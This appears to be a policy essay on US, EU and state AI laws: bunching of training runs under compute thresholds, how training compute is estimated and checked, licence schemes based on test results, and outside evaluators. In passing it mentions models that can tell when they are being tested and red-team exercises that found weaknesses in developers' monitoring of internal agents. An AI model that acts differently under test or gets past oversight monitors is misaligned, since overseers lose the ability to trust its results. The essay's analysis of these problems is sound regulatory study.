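The main US programme for reporting toxic chemicals requires most plants to report their releases of a chemical only if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A plant that falls below these lines no longer appears in the public record.

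Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent one year and 9,900 pounds the next, and releases a tenth of it into the air each year. Its actual releases fall from 1,010 pounds to 990, but its reported releases fall from 1,010 pounds to zero because its solvent use is now below the reporting threshold. The reported reduction is about 50 times the real one. The plant hasn't lied, and it may not have been trying to avoid the rules.

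*What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses Massachusetts data to estimate how much reporting thresholds distort measures of environmental performance. According to an EPA summary of the research, the bias is potentially significant. AI regulators could misjudge a law in the same way if they relied on the reports it produces. If several developers trimmed their runs to just under 10^26 FLOP, the state would receive fewer risk summaries, and risk could appear to have fallen.

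The EPA addressed this problem for two especially dangerous substances by drastically lowering their thresholds, to 10 pounds for mercury in 2000 and 100 pounds for lead in 2001. That works for metals whose toxicity is well known, but to do the same for AI models, a regulator would first have to know which small models were dangerous.

### A line that developers want to cross

Firms can benefit from crossing some regulatory lines. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, so a developer may release more of a model than it otherwise would to qualify. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study this choice mathematically in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

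Their model has two companies. The first owns a general-purpose AI model and decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public). The second adapts it for a particular use, which is easier when the AI model is more open. They bargain over how to divide the revenue. Openness reduces what the first company can earn by charging for access, but it gains some reputation and saves on running the AI model for customers. The regulator chooses a threshold for what counts as open and a penalty, which is the cost of the duties on any AI model below that threshold.

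The first company responds in one of three ways. If the penalty is large enough relative to the threshold, it opens the model only as far as the threshold requires. If the penalty is too small, it keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, it withdraws the model from the market.

In one of the paper's examples, the first company keeps a weak model closed when there is no regulation. With an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 (in the model's units of revenue), it opens the model to exactly 0.6. The model's final performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27 because the second company can now improve it, and both companies earn more.

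Raising the threshold without raising the penalty can undo this. If the first company kept the 97% share of the revenue from closed access that it has in the regulated example, it would open the model to 0.6 only if the penalty were at least 0.035, and to 0.8 only if the penalty were at least 0.065. At a threshold of 0.8, the company would therefore pay the penalty of 0.05 and keep the model closed.

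The better a model is initially, the more revenue its owner gives up by opening it. Qiu and colleagues warn that developers of strong models may treat the penalty as a business expense. A compute threshold has a similar weakness because it changes the behaviour of developers near the line but hardly affects those with the most to gain from a very large model.

Exact bunching at the threshold results partly from the model's assumptions. The model reduces openness to a single number that both the company and the regulator know, whereas real developers argue about what "open source" means. It also leaves out the safety risks of releasing a powerful model, so the gains in the example aren't necessarily gains for society.

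### Is there bunching in AI training runs?

No published study appears to have tested for bunching in AI training, and the data are too thin for a convincing test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the US states' threshold, as of mid-2025. Epoch AI's list had numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP for only two models. By comparison, Morgan and Yang had several hundred observations around $10 billion, but too few banks at $50 billion to draw any conclusion.

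The estimates are also too imprecise to reveal an empty gap, even with hundreds of models. If crossing the line cost $25 million, the gap would run from 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The average error in Epoch AI's estimates from test scores is large enough to move a model from one side of that gap to the other.

Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP are probably not a case of bunching, because bunching would put them just under the line and many used far less compute. Anthropic also lobbies for a lower threshold, which a company trimming its runs to escape the rules would be unlikely to do.

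There may be little evidence of a response so far. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and developers may have planned some of this year's runs before it passed. According to the 2025 paper on domestic regulation, compliance should also cost a small fraction of what development does. If so, few developers will be close enough to the line to gain by staying under it. This is less certain at the EU's threshold, where $25 million in compliance costs would exceed the cost of computing for a run.

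A good test would compare the number of models just below a threshold with the number just above it, before and after the law. It would then repeat the comparison at levels with no legal significance, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, there may be enough models above 10^26 FLOP for this test by the end of 2028, provided developers report their compute accurately.

Even then, the figures could miss some avoidance. As *Beyond Training* (2026) notes, developers can restructure training so that less of the compute counts towards a threshold. They then give up less capability to stay under the line, so a wider range of developers find it worthwhile. If staying under meant giving up a quarter as much capability as in the example, developers with best runs of up to 3.2 × 10^26 would stay under.

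### Graduated duties

The simplest way to reduce bunching is to replace the single jump with several smaller ones. Suppose the $25 million of duties came in five steps of $5 million, at 10^26 FLOP and at each of the next four doublings. A developer would stop at a line only if its best run were less than 29% above it, and no developer would cut its compute by more than 23%, compared with 44% under the single line.

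With five lines instead of one, more developers would stop short of a line, but each would cut its run by less and escape only a fifth of the duties. If developers' best runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, developers would give up less than half as much profit to stay under the lines.

A cost that rises smoothly would give developers even less reason to cut their compute. If the duties cost nothing at 10^26 FLOP and rose by $25 million for each tenfold increase in compute, no developer would gain by cutting a training run by more than about 7%. Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor whom Morgan and Yang quote, compared capital requirements that increase with a bank's size to a progressive tax. Income tax avoids a notch in the same way, because a higher rate applies only to income above the bracket's lower limit.

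Some duties can't be divided like this. A regulator can require more hours of outside testing or more frequent audits for a larger model, but a developer either has to report serious incidents or it doesn't. Inexpensive all-or-nothing duties could apply from a low threshold, where they would cause little bunching. Expensive ones, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, will always create a notch somewhere.

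Adding steps also gives the regulator more thresholds to check. If it can barely tell 10^26 FLOP from 2 × 10^26, it can't run a system that adds a new duty each time compute doubles.

Raising the threshold regularly is another remedy, mainly for the drift described earlier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Developers would then bunch below the new line instead of the old one. Some might also postpone a run slightly above the threshold if they expected it to rise the next year.

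### Several triggers and the power to designate

A second trigger can make avoidance harder or easier, depending on how the law combines it with the first. Suppose the developer whose best run is 1.5 × 10^26 would lose $12 million by staying under the compute threshold and another $30 million by keeping its revenue under $500 million. If either trigger is enough to put it in the upper tier, the developer would have to give up $42 million to avoid $25 million of duties, so it accepts the duties. If the law requires both triggers, the developer can avoid the duties by trimming its training run and losing $12 million.

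California, New York and Illinois place a developer in their upper tier only if it meets both triggers, and South Korea requires three conditions at once. These laws spare small companies and harmless products, but they also let a developer escape by avoiding just one of the conditions. A rule that applies when a developer meets either trigger prevents this but covers more companies that pose little risk. A law could reduce that excess coverage by using two triggers specific to AI, such as the compute used in the developer's largest run and its total AI compute.

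The EU uses a different kind of "either" rule. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, so a developer that trims its run may still face the duties, which makes stopping short less attractive. In the example with a $25 million cost, if developers just under the line had a 50% chance of designation, stopping short would save them only $12.5 million on average, and the gap would shrink from 1.8 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26.

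Designation can also follow risk more closely than any numerical threshold. ICLE's *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, from a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, cites the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two others as evidence that size is only a rough guide to a bank's risk. It also objects that firms lobby to move or preserve a line once Congress has drawn it. Discretion would let a regulator act on other warning signs, but companies would still lobby the agency over individual decisions, which are harder for the public to follow than a number in a statute.

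Developers lose some certainty as well. A start-up with a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP can't assure investors that it will avoid the upper tier, and it may hold back a harmless product if it fears designation enough. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, although precise criteria would give developers new lines to stay under.

The power to designate developers below the compute threshold also depends on what the regulator knows, and those developers usually don't report their compute. If designations are rare because the agency lacks information, developers will take the threat of designation less seriously and treat the threshold as the only line that matters.

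## Can a regulator check how much compute was used?

Developers estimate how many operations a training run used, because no single meter counts them all. They calculate the total from either the model's design or the chips that trained it. A regulator checking the figure has to start from the same two calculations.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The design method needs two numbers. One is how many parameters the model has, which are the values that training adjusts. The other is how many tokens (words or parts of words) it learned from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

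training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware method ignores the design and looks at the chips:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of NVIDIA's H100, and utilisation is 40%:

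20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP

If both calculations described the same model, they would differ by a factor of 1.4, which is typical. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, compared the two methods on 23 models and found an average difference of about 1.4. They recommend that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which here is 8.1 × 10^25.

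All three figures are below 10^26, but a 5% error in one input can put the developer over that threshold. With 42 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the design method gives 1.01 × 10^26. The hardware method is most sensitive to utilisation, which is usually between 20% and 60% for language models. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, could say only that the run used between 3.5 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

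Other mistakes are much larger. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, training it on 40 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the full trillion in the formula would give a figure ten times too high. A chip's peak speed also depends on how precisely it stores numbers, and typically doubles when the precision is halved.

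The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines, as long as the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. California's SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, specifies neither a method nor a margin of error.

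### What counts as training

Before anyone can check a total, the law has to settle which computing belongs in it. A developer typically abandons some runs, generates part of its training data with another model, and fine-tunes the result. Consider a project with these invented figures:

| Part of the project | FLOP | Named in California's law | Counted under the EU guidelines | Counted by Casper and colleagues |
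|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A teacher model writing private training text | 2.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned runs | 1 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher model | 6 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **8 × 10^25** | **1.05 × 10^26** | **1.75 × 10^26** |

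The same project is below 10^26 by one count and well above it by another. California's figure is the least certain because the law says the total "shall include" the original run and later modifications, which leaves open whether anything else counts.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the broadest count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would include everything a developer spends on a project, because each exemption gives the developer a reason to move work into the exempt category. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the model V3 learned from.

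Casper and colleagues allow two main exemptions. Work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, doesn't count, because otherwise a developer near the threshold would have reason to test less. Models and data that other people have released free of charge don't count either. A developer could exploit this second exemption by publishing its own half-finished model and building on it, so regulators might still count anything the developer had released in, say, the previous six months.

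Erben and colleagues prefer a narrower count of compute that leaves out abandoned runs, because they argue that experiments advance the field more than they improve a particular model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would also leave these runs out. Casper and colleagues call this exclusion a loophole.

Under the broad count, the regulator must also decide how to attribute shared experiments. If an experiment that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP helped a company build three models, the regulator could add all of that compute to each model's total, or only a third. The narrow count is harder to verify, though, because hardware records show how long the chips were busy but not whether the developer later abandoned the work. A developer that subtracts abandoned runs from its total has only its own documents to prove that they were abandoned.

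Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to justify every estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could examine, much as companies do for their financial accounts. The report would also list reasoning training separately, which can improve a model far more per operation than pretraining. Epoch AI found that developers had been increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, growth that a single total would not show.

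### Fine-tuning and families of models

Under the EU guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). If the original run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a model it already covered, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

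Combining models raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer builds one large model out of ten that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission's guidelines put the total at 10^26 FLOP, because they count the compute behind all the combined parameters. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest compute figure among the ten, here 10^25 FLOP, because combining models doesn't add their abilities together. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule.

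Nobody has worked out a good rule for families of models. A developer may sell a dozen versions of one base model that differ by a little fine-tuning. Twelve nearly identical reports would waste time, but even a little fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour a lot. Casper and colleagues suggest regulating the developer or the whole family instead of each model, but they leave open how to define a family.

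### Who checks the figure now

Nobody independently checks how much compute a developer used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review from April 2026, examined the EU's AI Act, the rescinded US executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary arrangements. All three relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. The review didn't cover the newer US state laws, but those also leave the counting to developers.

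The Commission can request a provider's documentation, which must include the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. It can use these figures to check the provider's arithmetic, but they come from the provider.

The table lists evidence that could test those inputs. The readiness ratings come from the April review, except the one for developers' records, which comes from Erben and colleagues.

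| Evidence | What it can show | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' records | How the developer reached its total | The developer wrote them | Usable now in the EU |
| Cloud companies' records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Developers that own their chips | Usable now |
| Chip inventories | Who could carry out a large run | Whether they did | Trade data usable now; a registry needs some engineering |
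| Energy use | That a large cluster was busy | What it was doing | Usable now for rough detection |
| Features built into chips | The operations each chip performed | No tamper-resistant version exists | Needs research and development |

### Developers' records

The easiest check is to compare a developer's two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the comparison can't catch a developer that understates its total by a third. It also can't catch false figures that are consistent with each other.

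More detailed data doesn't necessarily help a regulator check how much compute was used. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, and logs for individual chips would overwhelm a small agency. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for averages instead.

A regulator could also test the model to see whether it performs suspiciously well for its reported compute. This worked better when developers used similar methods. Today a regulator couldn't tell from the results whether a developer was efficient or had underreported its compute, and Anthropic would be among the first developers suspected because its frontier models often used less than 10^26 FLOP.

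### Cloud companies' records

Companies that rent out chips already record how many each customer uses, for how long and with what network connections, for billing. These records put an upper limit on the compute a run could have used, so they are better evidence that a developer stayed under a threshold than that it crossed one. If a developer's only chips were 10,000 of the ones in the earlier example, rented for 100 days, it can't have crossed 10^26 FLOP, because even at full rated speed they would have performed only 8.6 × 10^25 operations. With 20,000 chips the limit is 1.7 × 10^26, so the developer could have crossed the threshold, but the records don't show whether it did.

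To narrow the range, the cloud company would have to work out how much of the time was used for training. Software can do this from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise what they do.

Each cloud company can see only its own customers' use, and none can see what is done by developers that own the chips they train on. When the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, the records are hardly independent. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, which makes checking harder for the Commission. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily request records from their cloud company and submit them as proof. Developers well below the threshold would find this easy, so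 a refusal might suggest that a developer is close to the threshold or above it.

### Chip inventories

A regulator could instead track who owns the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, entering it in a registry and checking a random sample in person. Fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023, so a registry could start with a short list of manufacturers.

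Outsiders can already estimate the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 6.9 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, enough for 69 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. One supplier's quarterly output is so far above the threshold that a regulator can infer almost nothing from a large company's stock of chips about whether a particular model crossed it. An inventory is more useful for ruling out small companies and finding large ones that have reported nothing.

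Inspectors can visit a data centre and confirm that the chips are there. The technology for this exists, but visits take a lot of staff time and show only what is happening that day.

### Energy use

Data centres already have electricity meters, and a long training run draws a lot of power at a steady rate. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run with 20,000 chips would use about 67 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. If the meter showed twice as much, the developer would have to explain what else the chips were used for.

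Power use that looks like AI training can have an innocent explanation, because climate models and other scientific computing can produce similar meter readings. No published study shows how often a regulator relying on power data would mistake other computing for AI training.

The regulator would also need the meter reading, not just the provider's own figure for energy use. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute as a measure partly because providers must track it anyway to calculate their energy consumption. If a provider calculates its energy use from its compute, the two figures will agree even if both are wrong.

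### Features built into the chips

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but NVIDIA designed them to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. They could still support reporting by cooperative companies.

Regulators could trust a meter on an uncooperative owner's hardware only if it were built into a newly designed chip. By one estimate cited in the April review, leading manufacturers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if work had begun that month, regulators could not rely on such meters before late 2031.

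Another approach uses a sealed area of the chip to produce a cryptographic certificate about the work the chip has done. In principle, a developer could use the certificate to prove that its training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without revealing the model's design. But the versions the review describes don't work across many chips at once, and a large training run uses thousands.

For the next few years, a regulator will have to combine paperwork, invoices and electricity readings. It could use these to catch a developer that reported a tenth of its real compute, but it couldn't reliably tell 9.6 × 10^25 operations from 1.01 × 10^26, which fall in different tiers under the state laws.

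### Why outsiders disagree about which models are over the line

Public sources disagree on whether any model has crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after SB 53 passed in September 2025, states that no current model meets the threshold and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold.

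Epoch AI's figure is more credible. Its estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model, was within a factor of five of the threshold, so a gap of several orders of magnitude can't be right. Epoch AI also publishes its reasoning and labels its weaker guesses, whereas Brookings gives no estimates for individual models. Epoch AI changed its assessment as models grew. In October 2024, its *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no models above 10^26 and predicted that the largest would pass that level in 2024 or 2025.

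But Epoch AI's estimates can be too uncertain to show whether a model crossed the legal threshold. It estimates that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimates between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based on a remark that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

If full-time specialists can't tell whether a well-known model is above or below the threshold, a journalist or a rival company has little chance of noticing that a developer has wrongly left itself out. California wants definitions that outsiders can verify, but they can't verify the present one for models near 10^26 operations. Publishing the total compute for each large model, with the method and the margin of error, would at least let outsiders compare it with what they know about chips and spending.

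### Inference and internal use

Even an accurate training total leaves out the computing power used to run the finished model, which is called inference. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and if the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times as high. The extra reasoning may let the model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

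*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review by the same author as the April one, found that the EU's AI Act, the rescinded US order and the UK's emerging code attach no duties to inference. In its hypothetical example, an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try many times. The second model would be far below every threshold in force.

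The EU counts inference only when a developer uses a model to generate private training data. Erben and colleagues would leave out inference after training, because customers often decide how much to use a model and the developer can't know the amount in advance. That is a fair objection to adding it to the training total. A combined total would also depend on a model's popularity. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and inference takes two, so a model uses as much compute on inference as on training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A harmless chatbot with millions of users would reach that point long before a dangerous model with ten users.

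The compute used for a single answer or task would be a better guide to what a model can do. A regulator could require a developer to test its model with as much reasoning as any customer can buy, and to repeat the tests whenever it raises that limit.

Much of the data already exists. The big providers count the tokens in each request because they charge for them, and several report reasoning tokens separately. *Beyond Training* rates token counting as usable now. It rates measuring the energy used by individual requests as speculative, and none of the providers it examined did this.

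Token counts are less helpful for internal use. A developer can run an unreleased model for months to write code or do research, with thousands of copies working at once. No customer receives a bill, so no outsider has a record of the tokens it produced. California requires large frontier developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but not to report the amount of compute involved. A regulator that knew only the training total couldn't tell whether a developer had stopped using the finished model or was running it on half the company's chips.

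## Can a regulator check what a developer says about safety?

A regulator can check a developer's reported compute against its chips, invoices and electricity bills. It has no comparable records for checking a claim such as "our model won't help anyone build a biological weapon". For that, it can test the model or have someone judge whether the claim follows from the developer's evidence.

### Making developers bet on test results

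An unsafe model will sometimes pass a safety test by luck. If it passes one time in five and attempts are free, a developer that tries ten times has an 89% chance of passing at least once. An entry fee discourages repeated attempts, because a developer whose model usually fails may pay more in fees than it expects to earn.

Singh and colleagues build their licence scheme on this idea. The developer chooses from several licences, each of which caps the price it may charge for its service at a level that depends on the test results. Suppose the fee is $1 million and the regulator wants only models that pass a certain test more than 60% of the time. The regulator offers a licence that is worth $1 million/0.6, or about $1.67 million, if the model passes and nothing if it fails.

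| Developer's chance of passing | Expected earnings | Left after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Only developers above 60% expect to gain money by entering. A developer at 60% breaks even, so it has no reason to enter, and those below 60% expect to lose money.

This licence meets Singh and colleagues' two conditions, obedience and feasibility. Obedience means that a developer that falls short of the requirement can't expect to earn more than the fee under any licence on offer. Feasibility means that every developer that meets the requirement can expect to earn more than the fee under at least one licence. If both hold, only compliant developers enter the market.

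A more reliable test allows a bigger reward. If developers that fall short pass at most 5% of the time, a pass can be worth up to 20 times the fee. At that maximum, a compliant developer that passes only half the time would expect a reward worth ten times the fee.

The value of a licence can also build up over a long test. It starts at the value of the fee, and after each question it becomes

new value = old value × (1 + λ(h − 0.6))

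Here h is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is how much the developer chooses to bet on its own system. With λ at 1, a right answer multiplies the licence's value by 1.4 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.4. A developer whose model is right 60% of the time gains nothing on average, because 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1. If the model is right 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 1.3, so after ten questions the licence is worth about 14 times the fee on average, unless the regulator has capped it lower. If the model is right half the time, the licence is worth about a third of the fee on average after ten questions.

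### Why a checklist can break the scheme

Singh and colleagues prove that some requirements can't be enforced this way, whatever licences the regulator offers. A system's evidence distribution is how often it produces each possible test result. A scheme that is both obedient and feasible exists only if the evidence distributions that fail the requirement form a closed and convex set.

"Convex" means a mix of failing systems must also fail. "Closed" means, roughly, that a system exactly on the borderline counts as failing. In the example above, the developer at 60% has to count as failing because any licence generous enough to attract it would also attract developers slightly below 60%.

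A requirement based on one average score is convex. If two models each score below 60%, a system that picks between them at random also scores below 60%. A checklist with several requirements may not be convex. Suppose a diagnostic model must be more than 70% accurate for men and more than 70% accurate for women. A model that is 90% accurate for men and 60% accurate for women fails, and so does a model with the reverse scores, but a system that picks between them at random with equal probability is 75% accurate for both groups and passes.

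| System | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | No |
| Model B | 50% | 95% | No |
| Each patient goes to A or B at random | 72.5% | 72.5% | Yes |

The expected earnings from any licence for the mixed system are the average of those for A and B. If a licence is worth 1.2 for the mixed system, it must be worth at least 1.2 for A or B, so a developer with a failing model will pay the fee of 1 and enter. If the regulator makes the licence less generous until developers of A and B wouldn't gain by entering, the mixed system's developer won't gain either and will stay out, even though its system meets both requirements.

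Singh and colleagues regard the mixed system as a way around the rules because the developer hasn't improved either model, though one could argue that it deserves its licence, since men and women do both get 72.5% accuracy. Their view is more convincing when the danger is misuse. Suppose one model is good at refusing to help with biological weapons but bad at refusing to help with cyberattacks, and another is the reverse. A system that switches between them might have a respectable refusal rate for both, but a criminal who is refused can repeat the request until it reaches the weaker model.

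The cautious remedy is to treat every possible mix of failing systems as failing too. This restores obedience, but it also excludes some compliant developers. For example, if the original checklist requires accuracy above 70% for both men and women, a model that scores 100% for men and 70% for women fails, as does one with the scores reversed. An even mix of the two scores 85% for each group, so the regulator has to exclude every system whose two scores average 85% or less. A developer with 80% accuracy for both groups comfortably meets the original requirements but can't get a licence worth the fee.

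Alternatively, the regulator could replace the checklist with a weighted average of the scores. With equal weights and a minimum above 70%, mixing failing models no longer helps. But model A, which gets half the women wrong, now passes with an average of 72.5%. This matters for AI safety because developers' frameworks usually cover several dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a good score on one doesn't make up for a bad score on another.

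### What happened in the experiments

Singh and colleagues tested their theory in three experiments. In the first, the regulator prohibited three patterns of test results. Each pattern had the same three possible outcomes, two of which came up 35% of the time and one 30%, and the 30% outcome was different in each pattern. A developer switched among the patterns at random, so each outcome came up a third of the time. A regulator that compared these results with each prohibited pattern separately found no match and granted a licence. When the regulator also prohibited mixes of the patterns, the developer had nothing to gain and stayed out.

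The second experiment used bird photographs. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by recognising the water instead of the bird. One developer trained its model in the standard way, and the model often relied on the background. A second developer used a method that concentrates on the groups of pictures a model does worst on. The fee was 15, and a licence could be worth at most 250. After the regulator had used 300 pictures to calibrate the test, the second developer's licence grew to the maximum, while the first developer never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

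In the third, a fairness rule required the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to be below 60 percentage points. Developers whose gap was too large stayed out, as intended. But compliant developers began to enter only when their gap was as low as about 45 points, because the regulator's estimate overstated the gap.

The experiments show that the mathematics works on data, but they used simulated developers that always did what paid best. Real developers might enter at a loss to win market share, or misjudge how well their model would do.

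### Dangers that are hard to test for

The theorem requires a measurable test of whatever the regulator is worried about. The chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe is harder to measure than its accuracy on bird photographs, partly because serious failures can be rare. If 3,000 attempts in a row fail to get dangerous instructions out of a model, a regulator can be about 95% confident that it gives them less than once in 1,000 attempts. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the regulator would need about 3 million failed attempts in a row. Both estimates assume that the testers are as inventive as the criminals who might misuse the model.

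A test is also only informative if the model behaves in it as it does elsewhere. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.2, so a good result may not show how the model behaves outside the test. Many safety claims are also about the developer's own practices rather than a model's answers. For example, a developer may say that it guards its models against theft, or that it would notice if one misbehaved while doing research inside the company.

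Outsiders can test some of these claims by attacking the safeguards. METR's *Updates* page lists two such exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed several new weaknesses. Such an exercise can disprove a claim that the monitoring catches everything, but it can't show that no weaknesses remain.

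For everything else, somebody has to read the developer's evidence and decide whether to believe it.

### Trust, then verify

California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law takes this approach because companies hold much of the technical expertise. They add that the law is meant to produce evidence for later laws, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. Any errors in that evidence will carry over into the later laws.

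So far, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say, because SB 53 doesn't require outside assessments. Singer and colleagues say the state will need a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also say California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be, which directly affects whether anyone can verify them. An auditor can't check a promise to "take appropriate precautions", but can check a promise to make 500 attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon and to hold back the model if more than five succeed.

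The yearly audits in Illinois will check compliance, meaning whether a developer did what it promised. In the example, the auditor could confirm that the developer made 500 attempts and counted the successes correctly. But if all 500 were crude requests that any model would refuse, the developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Judging whether the results support the developer's conclusion about safety takes more expertise than checking compliance.

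In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that speed up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had carried out the survey and reported it correctly would have missed these problems.

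### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models or read documents that developers chose to share. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

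Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement to give evaluators employee-like access, for a team from METR. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help criminals. Evaluators can instead examine that information and report their conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms are as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Apollo's are from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes them at length.

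| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
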